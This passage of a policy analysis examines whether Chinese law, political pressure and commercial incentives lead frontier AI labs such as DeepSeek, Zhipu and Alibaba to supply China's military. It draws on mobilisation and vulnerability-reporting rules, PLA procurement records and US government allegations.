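The fines are very small for a large company. The maximum for refusing to hand over data under Article 35 is 500,000 yuan, or roughly $74,000, and DeepSeek raised about a hundred thousand times as much in June 2026. Fear of the fine is unlikely to be why a lab would obey, and officials' informal means of pressure probably matter more.

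### Mobilisation for national defence

The army's strongest claim on civilian companies comes from the National Defence Mobilisation Law. The legislature revised it on 28 August 2026, and the new version took effect on 1 October. The law's purpose is to "convert economic and social strength into national defense capabilities", in the official English wording given in China Daily's *China revises defense mobilization law to boost security, modernize capabilities* (2026).

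*《中华人民共和国国防动员法》自2026年10月1日起施行* (2026), on the Communist Party news site 党建网, gives the official text of China's National Defence Mobilisation Law, which takes effect on 1 October 2026. Normally the standing committee of the national legislature decides on full or partial mobilisation, and the president issues the order (Article 13). If a direct threat needs an immediate response, the cabinet and the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, can take the necessary measures at once and report to the committee at the same time (Article 14). A threat to the country's sovereignty, unity, territory, security or "development interests" is enough, even if the country is not at war. Domino Theory reports that the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, therefore thinks Beijing could invoke the law short of war, which seems a fair reading of the text.

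Once the state has ordered mobilisation, it can take civilian property. The April draft in NPC Observer's *中华人民共和国国防动员法(修订草案)* (2026) let governments from county level up requisition "civilian resources" (facilities, equipment, premises and other goods) if stocks fell short. The final law also allows expropriation, which can mean taking ownership rather than temporary use. Local officials explained at a public lecture in Nanjing in November that owners of requisitioned property receive a certificate, get the property back after use, and are compensated if it is lost or damaged, according to 紫牛新闻's *国防动员人人有责 南京市鼓楼区开展专题解读* (2026).

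These rules suit physical property such as a lorry, a warehouse or a data centre full of Nvidia chips, but they suit an AI model badly. The Chinese word for "other goods" normally means physical things, and a promise to return property does little for a lab if the army keeps a copy of the model. The law therefore covers a lab's chips more clearly than its model weights. Even if a lab refused every military contract and published nothing, the government could still take over its data centre in a crisis. This gives supporters of chip controls an argument that doesn't depend on whether companies share anything. But the argument applies equally to chips owned by a bank or a video site, and the army would gain from seizing chips only if it had something useful to run on them.

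Methods come under Article 49, which requires ministries, after mobilisation, to organise "relevant units" to support organisations that have military research or production tasks, including with technology and personnel. This is the closest the law comes to compelling the transfer of know-how for military use. The article also requires companies that supply those organisations with technology, data or software to put those organisations' needs first. Even in peacetime, organisations with such tasks must store the technology, data and software they would need (Article 47). A lab that has taken on military work, or supplies an integrator that has, is therefore much more exposed than one that has done neither.

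Some companies must also perform defence service, which includes supporting military operations. Datenna's *What to know about China's 2026 National Defense Mobilization Law* (2026), a brief from a company that sells data on Chinese firms, lists the sectors that Article 60 covers. They include telecommunications and network security but not AI development, though a lab that sold security products might be covered.

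In peacetime an ordinary lab has fewer duties. It must complete whatever preparations the law requires of it (Article 10) and answer official surveys of what the country could mobilise. *专家解读新修订的国防动员法* (佟 2026), an interview with two legal and military scholars on the PLA's news site, describes the duty to supply survey data as new in this revision. Officials could plausibly use a survey to ask how many chips and engineers a lab has, but the survey would not give them the use of either. The draft also left room for requisition during military exercises, under separate rules made by the cabinet and the Central Military Commission, so requisition may not be limited to wartime or near-wartime.

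Several commentators claim that the law goes further than this. Hoffman, in *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization*, argues that the April draft makes a model such as Kimi K3, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, "a mobilizable asset" and makes integration into the system a continuous requirement. Her claim about continuous preparation is well supported. Her claim about the model itself is an inference, which is plausible for a real mobilisation, but the text contains no peacetime duty to hand a model over. Datenna states that Article 8 explicitly brings AI into the mobilisation system, and the Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *Beijing Is Preparing a Legal Framework for Mobilizing Resources* (2026) describes a separate section on AI, drones and cyberspace. The official text has no such chapter, and Article 8 refers only to "advanced technologies" and "emerging fields".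 The drafters very probably had AI in mind, but they didn't write specific duties for AI companies.

The state may also struggle to use its authority effectively. According to Domino Theory, China controls roughly 70 percent of the world's drone production, yet researchers at the Beijing Institute of Technology estimated that the industry could meet only 60 percent of the country's wartime needs. They attributed the shortfall mostly to the difficulty of mobilising civilian firms. If drone makers are hard to mobilise even though the army can use their products almost unmodified, AI labs may be too. The revision is partly meant to make mobilisation easier, but it is too recent to judge.

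### Reporting software flaws

The best precedent for a routine transfer from companies to the security services concerns software vulnerabilities, the flaws that let an attacker into a system. Rules on these have been in force since September 2021. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced how they work for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, in *Sleight of Hand* (2023):

1. A company learns of a flaw in a product it makes. It must report the flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours, including technical details, whether or not it has a fix ready.
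2. The ministry passes the report to a police notification centre and to the national computer emergency team, CNCERT/CC.
3. CNCERT/CC shares reports with partner organisations. Cary and Del Rosso found that these included the Beijing bureau of the MSS and a security company with past links to PLA hacking.

The MSS can therefore learn of a flaw while nearly everyone who uses the product is still exposed to it. This gives the ministry a form of first access without anyone having to threaten a company or even write to it. However, the ministry gets only information about the flaw, not the tool or expertise used to find it.

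The MSS has access to the reports, but the evidence that it uses them for hacking is circumstantial. Microsoft judged in its 2022 *Digital Defense Report* that hackers based in China were using more previously unknown flaws, and that this probably reflected the first full year of the rules. But the hackers could have found or bought the flaws themselves. Chinese law also seems to forbid such use, since Article 32 of the Cybersecurity Law lets departments use information from their cybersecurity work "solely for the needs of safeguarding cybersecurity". If the MSS does use the reports for hacking, this limit has failed, which would be a reason to expect little from the Data Security Law's similar limit on passing on companies' secrets.

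### Alibaba Cloud and Log4j

A prominent case soon tested the rules. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool built into much of the world's software. The flaw let attackers run their own commands on other people's servers. Alibaba Cloud told the Apache Software Foundation, the American non-profit that maintains Log4j, as security researchers in most countries would have done. The industry ministry heard about the flaw from someone else about two weeks later. In December it suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months as a partner in its platform for sharing information on security threats.

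Alibaba Cloud may not have broken the 48-hour rule, because the rule covers a company's own products and Log4j belonged to Apache. But the company used Log4j, and as a partner in the platform it may have had further commitments. The ministry evidently thought it should have been told sooner. The penalty was mild in material terms, but it was public and fell on one of China's largest technology groups, whose parent also develops the Qwen models.

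The state disciplined Alibaba Cloud, a leading company, for not telling it about the Log4j flaw in time. The company's engineers had not put reporting to the government first. They followed ordinary professional practice and told an American organisation before the state, which therefore did not have first access to one of the most serious flaws of the decade. Other companies have presumably learned from this and reported faster since then, which would make the case a poor guide to what happens now.

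### When AI models find the flaws

The rules date from when people found most flaws one at a time. Models such as MiniMax's M4 now find them in bulk, which could greatly increase the number of reports to the ministry. Programmers can't fix thousands of flaws as fast as a model can find them, so many would remain unpatched for weeks after the ministry had learned of them.

It is uncertain how much of this a lab must report. The duty in Article 24 of the amended Cybersecurity Law, like the 48-hour rule, covers flaws in a provider's own products and services. On a strict reading, it does not cover flaws that a model finds in somebody else's code, and the 2021 rules only encourage finders to report those to the state. The 2021 rules also forbid giving unpublished details to foreigners other than the product's maker. A lab in MiniMax's position could therefore warn Apache, but could not share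 its list with a foreign security company. After what happened to Alibaba Cloud, the lab might well tell the ministry too.

How much the MSS would gain from a lab's vulnerability reports depends on which models it can run itself. If a lab publishes the weights of its best bug-finding model, the MSS can run the model on any code it likes and doesn't need the lab's reports. Foreign defenders can also run it and fix the flaws they find. The reports would be most useful to the MSS if a Chinese lab kept back a model that could find flaws no other model could, as MiniMax partly did when it weakened M4's public version. The state could then get the model's most dangerous results without having the model. Anthropic's claim that the party would have had first access to a Chinese equivalent of Mythos is most plausible in this case, at least for access to the flaws the model found.

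China has no rule that makes a lab send new weights or training methods to a ministry within days. The closest rule is Article 19 of the 2023 interim measures on generative AI. During an inspection, a company that offers AI services to the public must explain its training data and how its algorithms work, and give regulators the technical support they need. Regulators can learn a good deal about a lab's methods this way. But the measures concern public services, so they apply less clearly to a model that a lab keeps in-house. They also require officials to keep commercial secrets confidential.

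### No known case against a frontier lab

There is no public case of the Chinese authorities using any of these laws to take unpublished weights or training methods from a frontier lab. The Alibaba Cloud suspension comes closest, but it concerned a single flaw in third-party software.

Secrecy weakens this evidence but doesn't make it worthless. Tanner notes that anyone who helps the intelligence agencies must keep secret what they learn about the work. NKK's *Kinas underrättelselag* (2025), an analysis from Sweden's national China centre, adds that China now also protects "work secrets", a vaguer category for information that falls short of a state secret but could do harm if leaked. Still, the Log4j suspension became public within weeks, and routinely taking models from several competing companies would involve many people, some of whom would later move abroad.

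In peacetime, China's police and intelligence services, including the PLA's own, have a legal basis for demanding a lab's files and its engineers' help, and the lab has no dependable way to refuse. In a mobilisation, the government can take the lab's chips and direct its expertise to military work. The statutes don't show whether the state has ever used these powers on a lab like DeepSeek.

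## Political pressure and commercial incentives

A Chinese lab can end up working for the PLA without anyone invoking a law that requires it. The lab may want the contract, or it may decide that helping is the easiest way to get something else from the government, such as a licence, an investor or permission for its chief scientist to travel. Such pressures grew in 2026, but most of those on public record serve to keep AI technology inside China. They are weaker evidence that the technology goes to the PLA.

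### Military-civil fusion in policy and in practice

Chinese leaders have been trying for decades to join the country's civilian and defence industries. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping encouraged state arms makers to produce civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced the term military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it a pillar of defence policy and put more emphasis on bringing civilian technology into the armed forces. Beijing now uses the term less in public, but its aims seem unchanged, according to the CSET study *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025).

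American officials have often described military-civil fusion as an accomplished fact. In January 2020 Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, said that Chinese companies and researchers must share technology with the military under penalty of law. Kania and Laskai (2021) found no such law and called the fusion "primarily aspirational" in *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. A law to promote fusion had been on the Chinese legislature's agenda since 2012 and was still unfinished when they wrote, which they took as a sign that Beijing did not think its existing powers were enough.

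Their figures support the sceptical view. Chinese experts estimated in 2019 that only 2 percent of the country's private high-tech companies did defence work, mostly in auxiliary roles, up from less than 1 percent in 2010. About 1,000 private companies held the licence for weapons research and production in 2016, though not every military supplier needs one. More than 35 investment funds for military-civil fusion had appeared since 2015, aiming to raise a combined total of over $68.5 billion. But some apparently spent less than they raised, and some may have sent money back to the state-owned arms makers that the policy was supposed to expose to competition.

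Kania and Laskai, like Daum, think the state could force a company to cooperate with or without a law. But they doubt that it does so routinely or that coercion would work as a general policy, because a modern weapon has tens of thousands of components from thousands of suppliers, and officials can't run such a network by threats. China's policy therefore relies more on incentives than on coercion.

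This argument is persuasive for a fighter aircraft, but less so for an AI model, whose weights a lab could copy and hand over in an afternoon. Kania and Laskai accept that coercion can work selectively, against "certain inventions", and an unreleased frontier model is an especially good example. Threats would be less effective at getting engineers to help adapt it. Their argument is therefore a better reason to doubt that labs give the PLA sustained technical support than to doubt that the state could obtain a particular model.

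CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) has since taken a much harsher view. It says the Chinese Communist Party "collapses the boundaries between state, military, and private sector" and treats advanced AI as an instrument of great-power competition. The footnote to that sentence cites two earlier CNAS papers, but one of them, *Myths and Realities*, reported that most Chinese companies were not known to be deeply involved with the military, and that companies that wanted to sell to it complained of red tape.

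*Red Lines* is mainly about what the party wants and could do, while Kania and Laskai looked at what had happened by 2020. The policy may have become more effective since then. Lee (2025), in *The Role of Military-Civil Fusion in PLA Strategy*, concludes that military-civil fusion has accelerated the PLA's modernisation. Kania told a congressional commission in *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion* (2023) that it was a "consequential component" of Beijing's strategy, but she could say that and still think the results had so far been disappointing. Still, a claim that the boundaries have collapsed is about practice, and supporting it would require more recent figures of the kind Kania and Laskai collected.

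### Party committees and state investors

Kania and Laskai count party committees inside technology companies, and cheap finance for companies that serve party goals, among the forms of "soft coercion" that may be making companies more obedient. According to the research they cite on Chinese corporate governance, even state-owned companies do not always follow the party's orders, and their compliance is often symbolic when they do. Among private companies, the best predictor of compliance was whether the chief executive or the board had political connections. A party committee at a lab therefore reveals fairly little, and it would be more useful to know about the founder's political connections.

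State investors supplied 27 percent of the 105.5 billion yuan (US$15.8 billion) that DeepSeek raised in its second funding round, compared with 2 percent of the first, according to figures from The Information relayed by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 (2026). The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* lists some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions among the investors, including the insurer China Life and the chipmaker SMIC.

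These shares give the state very little formal control. The second-round vehicle holds 17.3 percent of DeepSeek, and if stakes are proportional to the money invested, the state's part of that is slightly under 5 percent of the company. *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026) reports that the vehicle's investors have no votes. The national AI fund was an exception to this arrangement in the first round, but it contributed only about 980 million yuan.

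Investors without votes can still matter to a company that needs other things from the state. DeepSeek has engaged CITIC Securities, one of its new state-backed investors, to prepare a listing on Shanghai's STAR market, and 郑 reports that people familiar with the plan have confirmed it. Regulators must approve the listing. DeepSeek may also need domestic chips, and SMIC is China's leading producer of them. American export controls could increase the state's leverage over DeepSeek, because a lab that can't buy Nvidia's best chips depends more on suppliers that answer to Beijing.

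Subsidising a lab's compute would give officials more leverage than holding a small stake in it, because they could withdraw the compute in the middle of a training run. DeepSeek can pay for its own compute with its billions in new funding, but poorer labs are more exposed to this pressure. A British research institute quoted in Defense One's *The big threat left out of Xi’s parade* (2025) concludes that the state "shapes the wider environment for China's AI firms rather than mandating direct control". DeepSeek's funding fits that description, although the company has moved closer to the state since the institute wrote.

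### Travel limits on AI staff

According to NDTV, The Information reported in March 2025 that High-Flyer, DeepSeek's parent company, was holding the passports of key research staff, and that the government had a direct say in who could invest. Officials in Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, were screening potential investors before they could meet the company's managers. The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* adds that it was unclear whether the company or the authorities had imposed the travel limits.

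By May 2026 government agencies were imposing travel limits themselves, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). Its anonymous sources said leading AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official approval to go abroad. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (Ghosh, 2026). Company policy is hard to separate from government guidance in practice, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. Employers collect engineers' passports on the grounds that the engineers may have access to state or commercial secrets.

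The limits widened again in September, when new rules took effect that let the authorities ban anyone who endangers China's "industrial or technological security" from leaving the country, according to *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (The New Indian Express, 2026). Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed permission, even for short trips, according to the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026).

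All these measures are meant to stop leaks to foreigners, and none of the reports describes officials asking a lab for anything on the army's behalf. But the measures do make such a request harder to refuse. An engineer who objects to military work can normally resign and take a job abroad, but not if the employer is holding their passport. Executives need a new approval for each trip, so they have to keep asking the state for favours.

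### Manus and the draft export controls

Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, a company with Chinese origins that makes AI agents, increased Chinese officials' fears of losing technology and talent. Beijing eventually made Meta unwind the deal and took steps to limit American investment in companies with sensitive technology, according to a Bloomberg report that InternetUA relayed.

The order was reportedly meant to keep Manus's technology and people in China, and the report mentions no military use. But it also affects other founders' expectations. Founders of Chinese AI companies who hope to sell to an American company have a strong reason to avoid ties to the PLA, but that reason is much weaker if Beijing will block the sale anyway.

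In October 2026 the government turned to the technology itself. The commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of those whose export China bans or restricts, as Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says*, reports. Companies would have to register before exporting a listed technology. Public comment closed on 15 November. Most of the detail comes from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV:

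- The draft sets thresholds for large models at more than 10^26 operations of training compute, more than 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the global top ten for capability.
- It bans the export of models trained on what the state classes as "core data" and restricts those trained on "important data", whatever their size.
- It bans the export of agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work, and restricts other agents above a set level of performance.
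- It also lists the design of AI chips and the fast connections inside large computing clusters.

Foreigners could still use a restricted model through a website, an app or an API. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that the draft distinguishes between letting someone abroad use a service and transferring the underlying technology. Yuyuan Tantian said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and obtained the right to release models openly and license them overseas. Neither company immediately replied to Reuters' request for comment.

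As reported, the draft does not require anyone to give a model to the PLA, but it could indirectly give the PLA the first access that Anthropic warned about. If the ministries refused to let a lab publish a model's weights, Chinese customers, possibly including the military, could still install the model, while foreign armies could not. The early approvals for DeepSeek and MiniMax suggest that officials do not intend to block ordinary releases, but they would have to decide again when a lab produced a much more dangerous model. A lab that wants its next registration approved also has one more reason to stay on good terms with officials.

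### Why a company might keep its distance

But military work can hurt a company's business abroad. Kania and Laskai expected visible involvement with the PLA to become a liability for companies with global ambitions, such as Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. Their prediction concerned only visible involvement, though, and Baidu had set up a joint laboratory with CETC, a state-owned maker of military electronics, that reportedly worked on AI for command and control. The fear of losing foreign customers may therefore do more to keep such work quiet than to prevent it.

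Foreign shareholders can limit a Chinese company's military work. When Kania and Laskai wrote, companies with investors from abroad, or even from Hong Kong or Macau, could not get the licences needed to participate fully in military projects. They mention the security company Qihoo 360, which left the American stock market and relisted in China, apparently to prove its loyalty. The rule was a problem for internationally owned groups such as Alibaba and Tencent, but it is much less clearly one for DeepSeek, which had no outside investors until 2026.

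American sanctions should be a further deterrent, but they deter little if companies expect to escape them, and Washington has used them sparingly. According to *Red Lines*, no Chinese AI developer has faced American sanctions of any kind since 2024. This overlooks Zhipu, which was added to the Entity List in January 2025, but it is broadly right about the others. McFaul and colleagues found that the vast majority of the private companies and research institutions in their data were under no US sanctions, even though they had openly won PLA contracts.

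Listing a company can also backfire, because a company that has already lost its American suppliers has less reason to turn down military customers. In late 2019, the US government listed iFlytek, a speech-recognition company that had worked on surveillance in Xinjiang and Tibet. A former subsidiary, iFlytek Digital, later won more of the PLA's published AI contracts than any other nontraditional vendor, though it may well have won them without the listing, given iFlytek's earlier work for the security services.

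Military work is often unattractive to private companies. They have to meet licensing and confidentiality requirements before they can sell to the PLA, and state-owned arms makers still have a protected position, especially in major weapons. The contracts are also small. Among the regular suppliers that McFaul and colleagues studied, the average contract for a nontraditional vendor was worth $170,048. AI contracts with published values totaled $535.5 million over two years, about a thirtieth of what DeepSeek raised in its second round.

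Even so, 3,789 organisations appear as bidders in the data. McFaul and colleagues explain that a small public contract can lead to larger ones that the PLA awards by invitation. Margins can be higher than in the crowded civilian market, and registered suppliers get subsidies and some prestige. These rewards matter much more to a young drone company than to a lab valued at 600 billion yuan. Money alone should therefore attract mostly small specialists to the PLA. A frontier lab that took up military work would more likely do so for political reasons or out of conviction.

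### Companies that have resisted

The best-documented refusal by large Chinese technology companies concerns credit data. In March 2018 China's central bank launched Baihang, a credit-scoring company meant to cover some 460 million people with no formal credit history. Tencent and Alibaba's affiliate Ant Financial held data on many of them. According to TechNode (2019), the central bank made both companies shareholders in Baihang and expected them to hand over the data smoothly.

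In September 2019 the Financial Times reported, citing two people familiar with the project, that Tencent and Alibaba were withholding their customers' loan data. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *China* (2019) reproduces part of the article. A week later Caixin Global (2019) reported that Tencent's chairman, Pony Ma, and Ant's chief executive, Eric Jing, had stepped down as legal representatives of the two groups' credit-scoring businesses. Both companies called the changes routine, but market observers thought they were pulling back from a business they no longer expected to get a licence for.

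The government returned to the issue after a broad crackdown on the technology giants. The central bank ordered more than a dozen companies, including Tencent and the delivery company Meituan, to share user data with Baihang and a second state-backed credit scorer, Pudao. Central Banking's *PBoC pushes big techs to hand over user data, report says* reports that some were still resisting. One of their objections, according to China Banking News, was that their competitor JD.com owned a quarter of Pudao. It adds that platforms had kept selling data directly to banks after the central bank tried to restrict the practice, partly because the state-backed scorers charged more.

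Resistance therefore gained the companies years of delay and some room to bargain, but the state kept its demand and returned to it in a stronger position. Kania and Laskai describe a similar, smaller case. When the internet regulator asked the ride-hailing company Didi for user data, Didi was reluctant at first, then supplied it as paper printouts, which were much harder to use. A lab could similarly give officials a model's weights with poor documentation and no help running them.

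These cases are an imperfect guide to what a lab would do if the army wanted its model. The central bank needed a steady flow of data, so the companies could keep delaying, whereas the army may need only a single copy of a model. The companies also had a clear commercial reason to refuse, because the data was valuable and a competitor part-owned one of the recipients. The PLA doesn't compete with DeepSeek for customers, and giving it a copy would do little harm to DeepSeek's business unless the copy leaked or foreign clients found out. Refusing an army request made in the name of national security would probably also be riskier than refusing a central bank over credit scores. The cases show that Chinese companies don't automatically do whatever an official asks, but they give little reason to expect a lab to keep refusing on a military matter that the leadership cared about.

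### Who wins the PLA's AI contracts

McFaul and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on which organisations supply the PLA. They collected 2,857 AI-related contract award notices that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024, using keyword searches and language models to find the notices and extract the details, and checked a sample by hand. The notices named 1,560 different winners. They then looked more closely at the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts, after crediting subsidiaries' contracts to their parent organisations.

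They sorted these repeat winners into state-owned enterprises, research institutions and nontraditional vendors, meaning companies that report no state ownership. Nearly three quarters were nontraditional vendors, which together won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups. The money was distributed very differently:

| Type of supplier | Repeat winners | Disclosed contract value | Average contract |
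|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Research institutions | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

Nontraditional vendors thus received about 26 percent of the disclosed value. Eleven of the fifteen organisations with the most contracts were state-owned companies or research institutions tied to the defence sector, and CETC led the state-owned group with 90 contracts. Established suppliers still dominate, although private companies have a real share of the smaller work and some have taken on larger projects. Sichuan Tengden, founded in 2016 by a former fighter aircraft designer, sold the PLA Rocket Force a complete combat drone, one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector supplying a whole weapons system.

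The number of awards is also rising. The PLA published 1,249 from May to December 2024, compared with 1,039 in the same months of 2023. The study reports this as a 16 percent increase, but its counts show an increase of 20 percent.

The data exclude classified contracts, so they almost certainly understate what the PLA buys. "AI-related" is a broad category that covers drones, virtual reality and logistics systems as well as language models. A company that reports no state ownership may still have state money behind it, as Tengden does from two provincial-level governments. McFaul and colleagues acknowledge these limits and say it is unclear whether military-civil fusion caused the trends they found. Their finding that most of these suppliers were not under US sanctions reflects decisions made in Washington. It does not support Defense One's conclusion that China was working to "trick consumers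 around the world" into helping its military.

Readers are most likely to misinterpret the figure of nearly three quarters, which is the share of repeat suppliers that report no state ownership. Amodei's argument depends on the share of private AI companies that supply the PLA, which can be very low even when the first figure is high. If China had 5,000 private AI companies, including all 243 nontraditional vendors, about 5 percent of private AI companies would be repeat suppliers. If there were only 1,000, the share would be 24 percent. Both percentages could be too low, because most of the 1,560 winners won only once and McFaul and colleagues did not classify them. They could also be too high, because many of the vendors make drones or simulators and would not count as AI companies under a narrower definition. The 2 percent that Kania and Laskai report is a share of private companies, as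 the argument requires, but it dates from 2019 and covers high-tech companies in general.

The supplier share is even less informative about whether frontier labs work for the PLA, because there are so few of these labs. *Red Lines* counts seven leading Chinese developers: Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu. If none of them were on the list of repeat winners and all seven joined it, the share of nontraditional vendors would rise only from 71.9 to 72.5 percent.

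McFaul and colleagues describe some of the vendors individually. These sell drones, satellite data, speech processing and combat simulations, and none is among the seven. Only five of the repeat winners are based in Zhejiang, although the province is home to DeepSeek and Alibaba and has become a centre of AI development. This suggests that in 2023 and 2024 the PLA bought its AI mostly from specialists and old suppliers, and rarely, at least in public, from the companies training the best models.

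However, the notices stop in December 2024, a few weeks before R1 made DeepSeek famous. Until then, the PLA had much less reason to want a Chinese language model. DeepSeek is not among the vendors the study describes, but that is no evidence about what the PLA or DeepSeek has done since.

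## What is known about DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba

Since DeepSeek became famous in January 2025, American officials, reporters and researchers have published a lot about how particular Chinese labs may be helping the PLA. The evidence on DeepSeek is mostly purchasing documents in which military units ask for its models, plus a State Department accusation that goes much further than those documents. The evidence on Zhipu is a congressional report of visits by people linked to a military cyber unit. The evidence on Alibaba is a White House memo and a later Pentagon listing on different grounds. The newspaper that obtained the memo could not verify its claims.

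### The State Department's allegation against DeepSeek

In June 2025 a senior State Department official, speaking anonymously, told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to. The official said this support "goes above and beyond open-source access" to the company's models. According to NDTV's *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*, which carries the Reuters story, the official said that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the PLA and of bodies linked to the defence industry, and that it had provided technology services to PLA research institutions. The official also said that the company was sharing user information and statistics with Beijing's surveillance apparatus and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get restricted chips.

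Only the technology services would directly help the PLA. The 150 mentions could all come from units that wanted to run a free model. User data is useful to an intelligence service, but it isn't an advance in AI, and the shell companies concern where DeepSeek gets its chips. So the claim that DeepSeek does more for the PLA than publish its weights depends on the phrase "technology services", which is vague. It might mean that DeepSeek's engineers spent months fitting a model to a weapons institute's data, or that the institute opened a paid API account like any other customer.

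Reuters could not verify the procurement figures. Three sources supported part of the chip allegation, telling Reuters that DeepSeek had bought Nvidia H100 chips after the export ban, though far fewer than the 50,000 that another AI company's chief executive had claimed. Nvidia disputed this, saying that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800 chips. Reuters cites no second source for the military allegation. DeepSeek did not answer questions about its privacy practices or its chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries did not respond. DeepSeek's silence is weak evidence of anything, since it was just as slow to answer Reuters in 2026 about its export registrations, a matter on which it had nothing to hide.

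A State Department spokesperson repeated the central sentence almost word for word in October 2025, which makes it the department's position and not just one official's opinion. But the spokesperson offered no new evidence, and the quoted statement does not include the part about going beyond open-source access. Washington has since postponed formally listing DeepSeek, so no published finding explains the basis for the claim.

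The State Department's word "willingly" also matters because, if it is accurate, nobody had to force DeepSeek's researchers to do anything, and what Chinese law can compel becomes less important in DeepSeek's case. Amodei argued instead that the researchers may mean well but have to answer to an authoritarian government. Willingness is hard to establish from outside. American intelligence may have intercepted messages or have a source in the company, so the allegation could be well founded, but a reader who has seen only the allegation can't give it much more weight than the department's general reliability deserves.

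### DeepSeek in tenders, patents and papers

In October 2025 Reuters published a review of hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records, which NDTV carried as *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*. Reuters found a dozen tenders from PLA entities that year that indicated use of DeepSeek models, and one that referred to Alibaba's Qwen. This count and the official's 150 could both be right, because the official counted mentions, several of which can appear in one document, and included the wider defence industry.

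The most visible example was the P60, a military vehicle that the state arms maker Norinco unveiled in February 2025. It can carry out combat-support tasks autonomously at 50 kilometres per hour, and it was supposedly powered by DeepSeek. Party officials promoted it as an early sign of what DeepSeek could do for the armed forces. Norinco showed it only weeks after R1 came out, which left little time for joint development and suggests that somebody added a published model to an existing vehicle. The company Landship Information Technology does this kind of integration for military vehicles, including Norinco's, using Huawei chips.

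Beihang University filed a patent on using DeepSeek to improve how drone swarms choose their actions against small, slow aircraft. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-powered system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they said would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this, and the comparison is odd, because the planners would have only about 17 seconds for each scenario. Both projects could have used downloaded weights, so they are evidence that open release can lead to military use of DeepSeek's models, but not that the company was involved. Reuters also could not establish whether all the products it read about existed. DeepSeek, Norinco and the Chinese defence ministry did not respond to its requests for comment.

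The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, published the study by Cheung and Lau the same week. Private companies won most of the PLA's DeepSeek contracts, and Shanxi 100 Trust, a company from northern China, has one of the biggest of these. It is eligible for classified projects, and its defence contracts, worth tens of millions of yuan, are for AI hardware built mainly around Huawei's processors. The company did not answer Reuters' questions about its relationship with Huawei and the PLA.

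A company like 100 Trust can sell the army a server that runs DeepSeek's models without involving DeepSeek. The award notices are therefore good evidence that the PLA buys through integrators, and they suggest that it can get what it wants without going to the lab. Cheung and Lau describe DeepSeek as moving "deeper into the orbit of the Party-state", which may be true, but contracts won by other companies are weak evidence for it. Their study is also not fully independent of the Reuters review, because the think tank gave Reuters its findings in advance. Only a few dozen notices called for DeepSeek over six months, on a PLA platform that posts around 25,000 notices a day, though most of what an army buys has nothing to do with AI.

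Some use does not go through tenders. Cheung and Lau report that a senior engineer at the Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute, who had worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighters, told Chinese media in May 2025 that his team was using DeepSeek, which he praised as a source of new research methods. Engineers in any country might say the same about a chatbot they liked.

### Which models the PLA has asked for

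Two sources from 2026 describe individual requests in more detail. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick, April 2026) draws on thousands of AI-related documents that the PLA published over three years. A joint report by two committees of the US House of Representatives in November cites further notices. IANS summarises that report in *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026).

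| Date of request | Models named | Purpose | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Zhipu's GLM | A military office network, with local adaptation | IANS |
| March 2025 | DeepSeek and other large models | A cyber range in Anhui province | McFaul and Bresnick |
| May 2025 | DeepSeek-70B, Qwen-32B | Modelling electromagnetic and infrared characteristics | McFaul and Bresnick |
| August 2025 | DeepSeek | Translation, documents, flight paths and image comparison | McFaul and Bresnick |
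| January 2026 | DeepSeek and Qwen | Servers for a command information system | IANS |
| May, probably 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax | Writing software and building agents on an internal network | IANS |
| 2 July, probably 2026 | DeepSeek or Qwen | Medical records and clinical decisions | IANS |
| 10 July, probably 2026 | DeepSeek | A cyber range | IANS |

McFaul and Bresnick also found a request for a DeepSeek-based system to control a group of unmanned vehicles, and another for a DeepSeek model to work with propaganda and "psychological attack" systems. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that the PLA was procuring DeepSeek models for swarms and cyber offence, the same two uses McFaul and Bresnick had described a month earlier. Anthropic may have been relying on their work, so the two accounts shouldn't count as separate evidence.

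The later requests name several labs at once, and the medical system could use either of two models. This makes sense if the PLA regards published Chinese models as interchangeable, but it would be strange if the PLA were buying from a lab that already worked closely with the military. The May 2026 request also required all four model families to run without internet access, so the labs would receive nothing back from their use.

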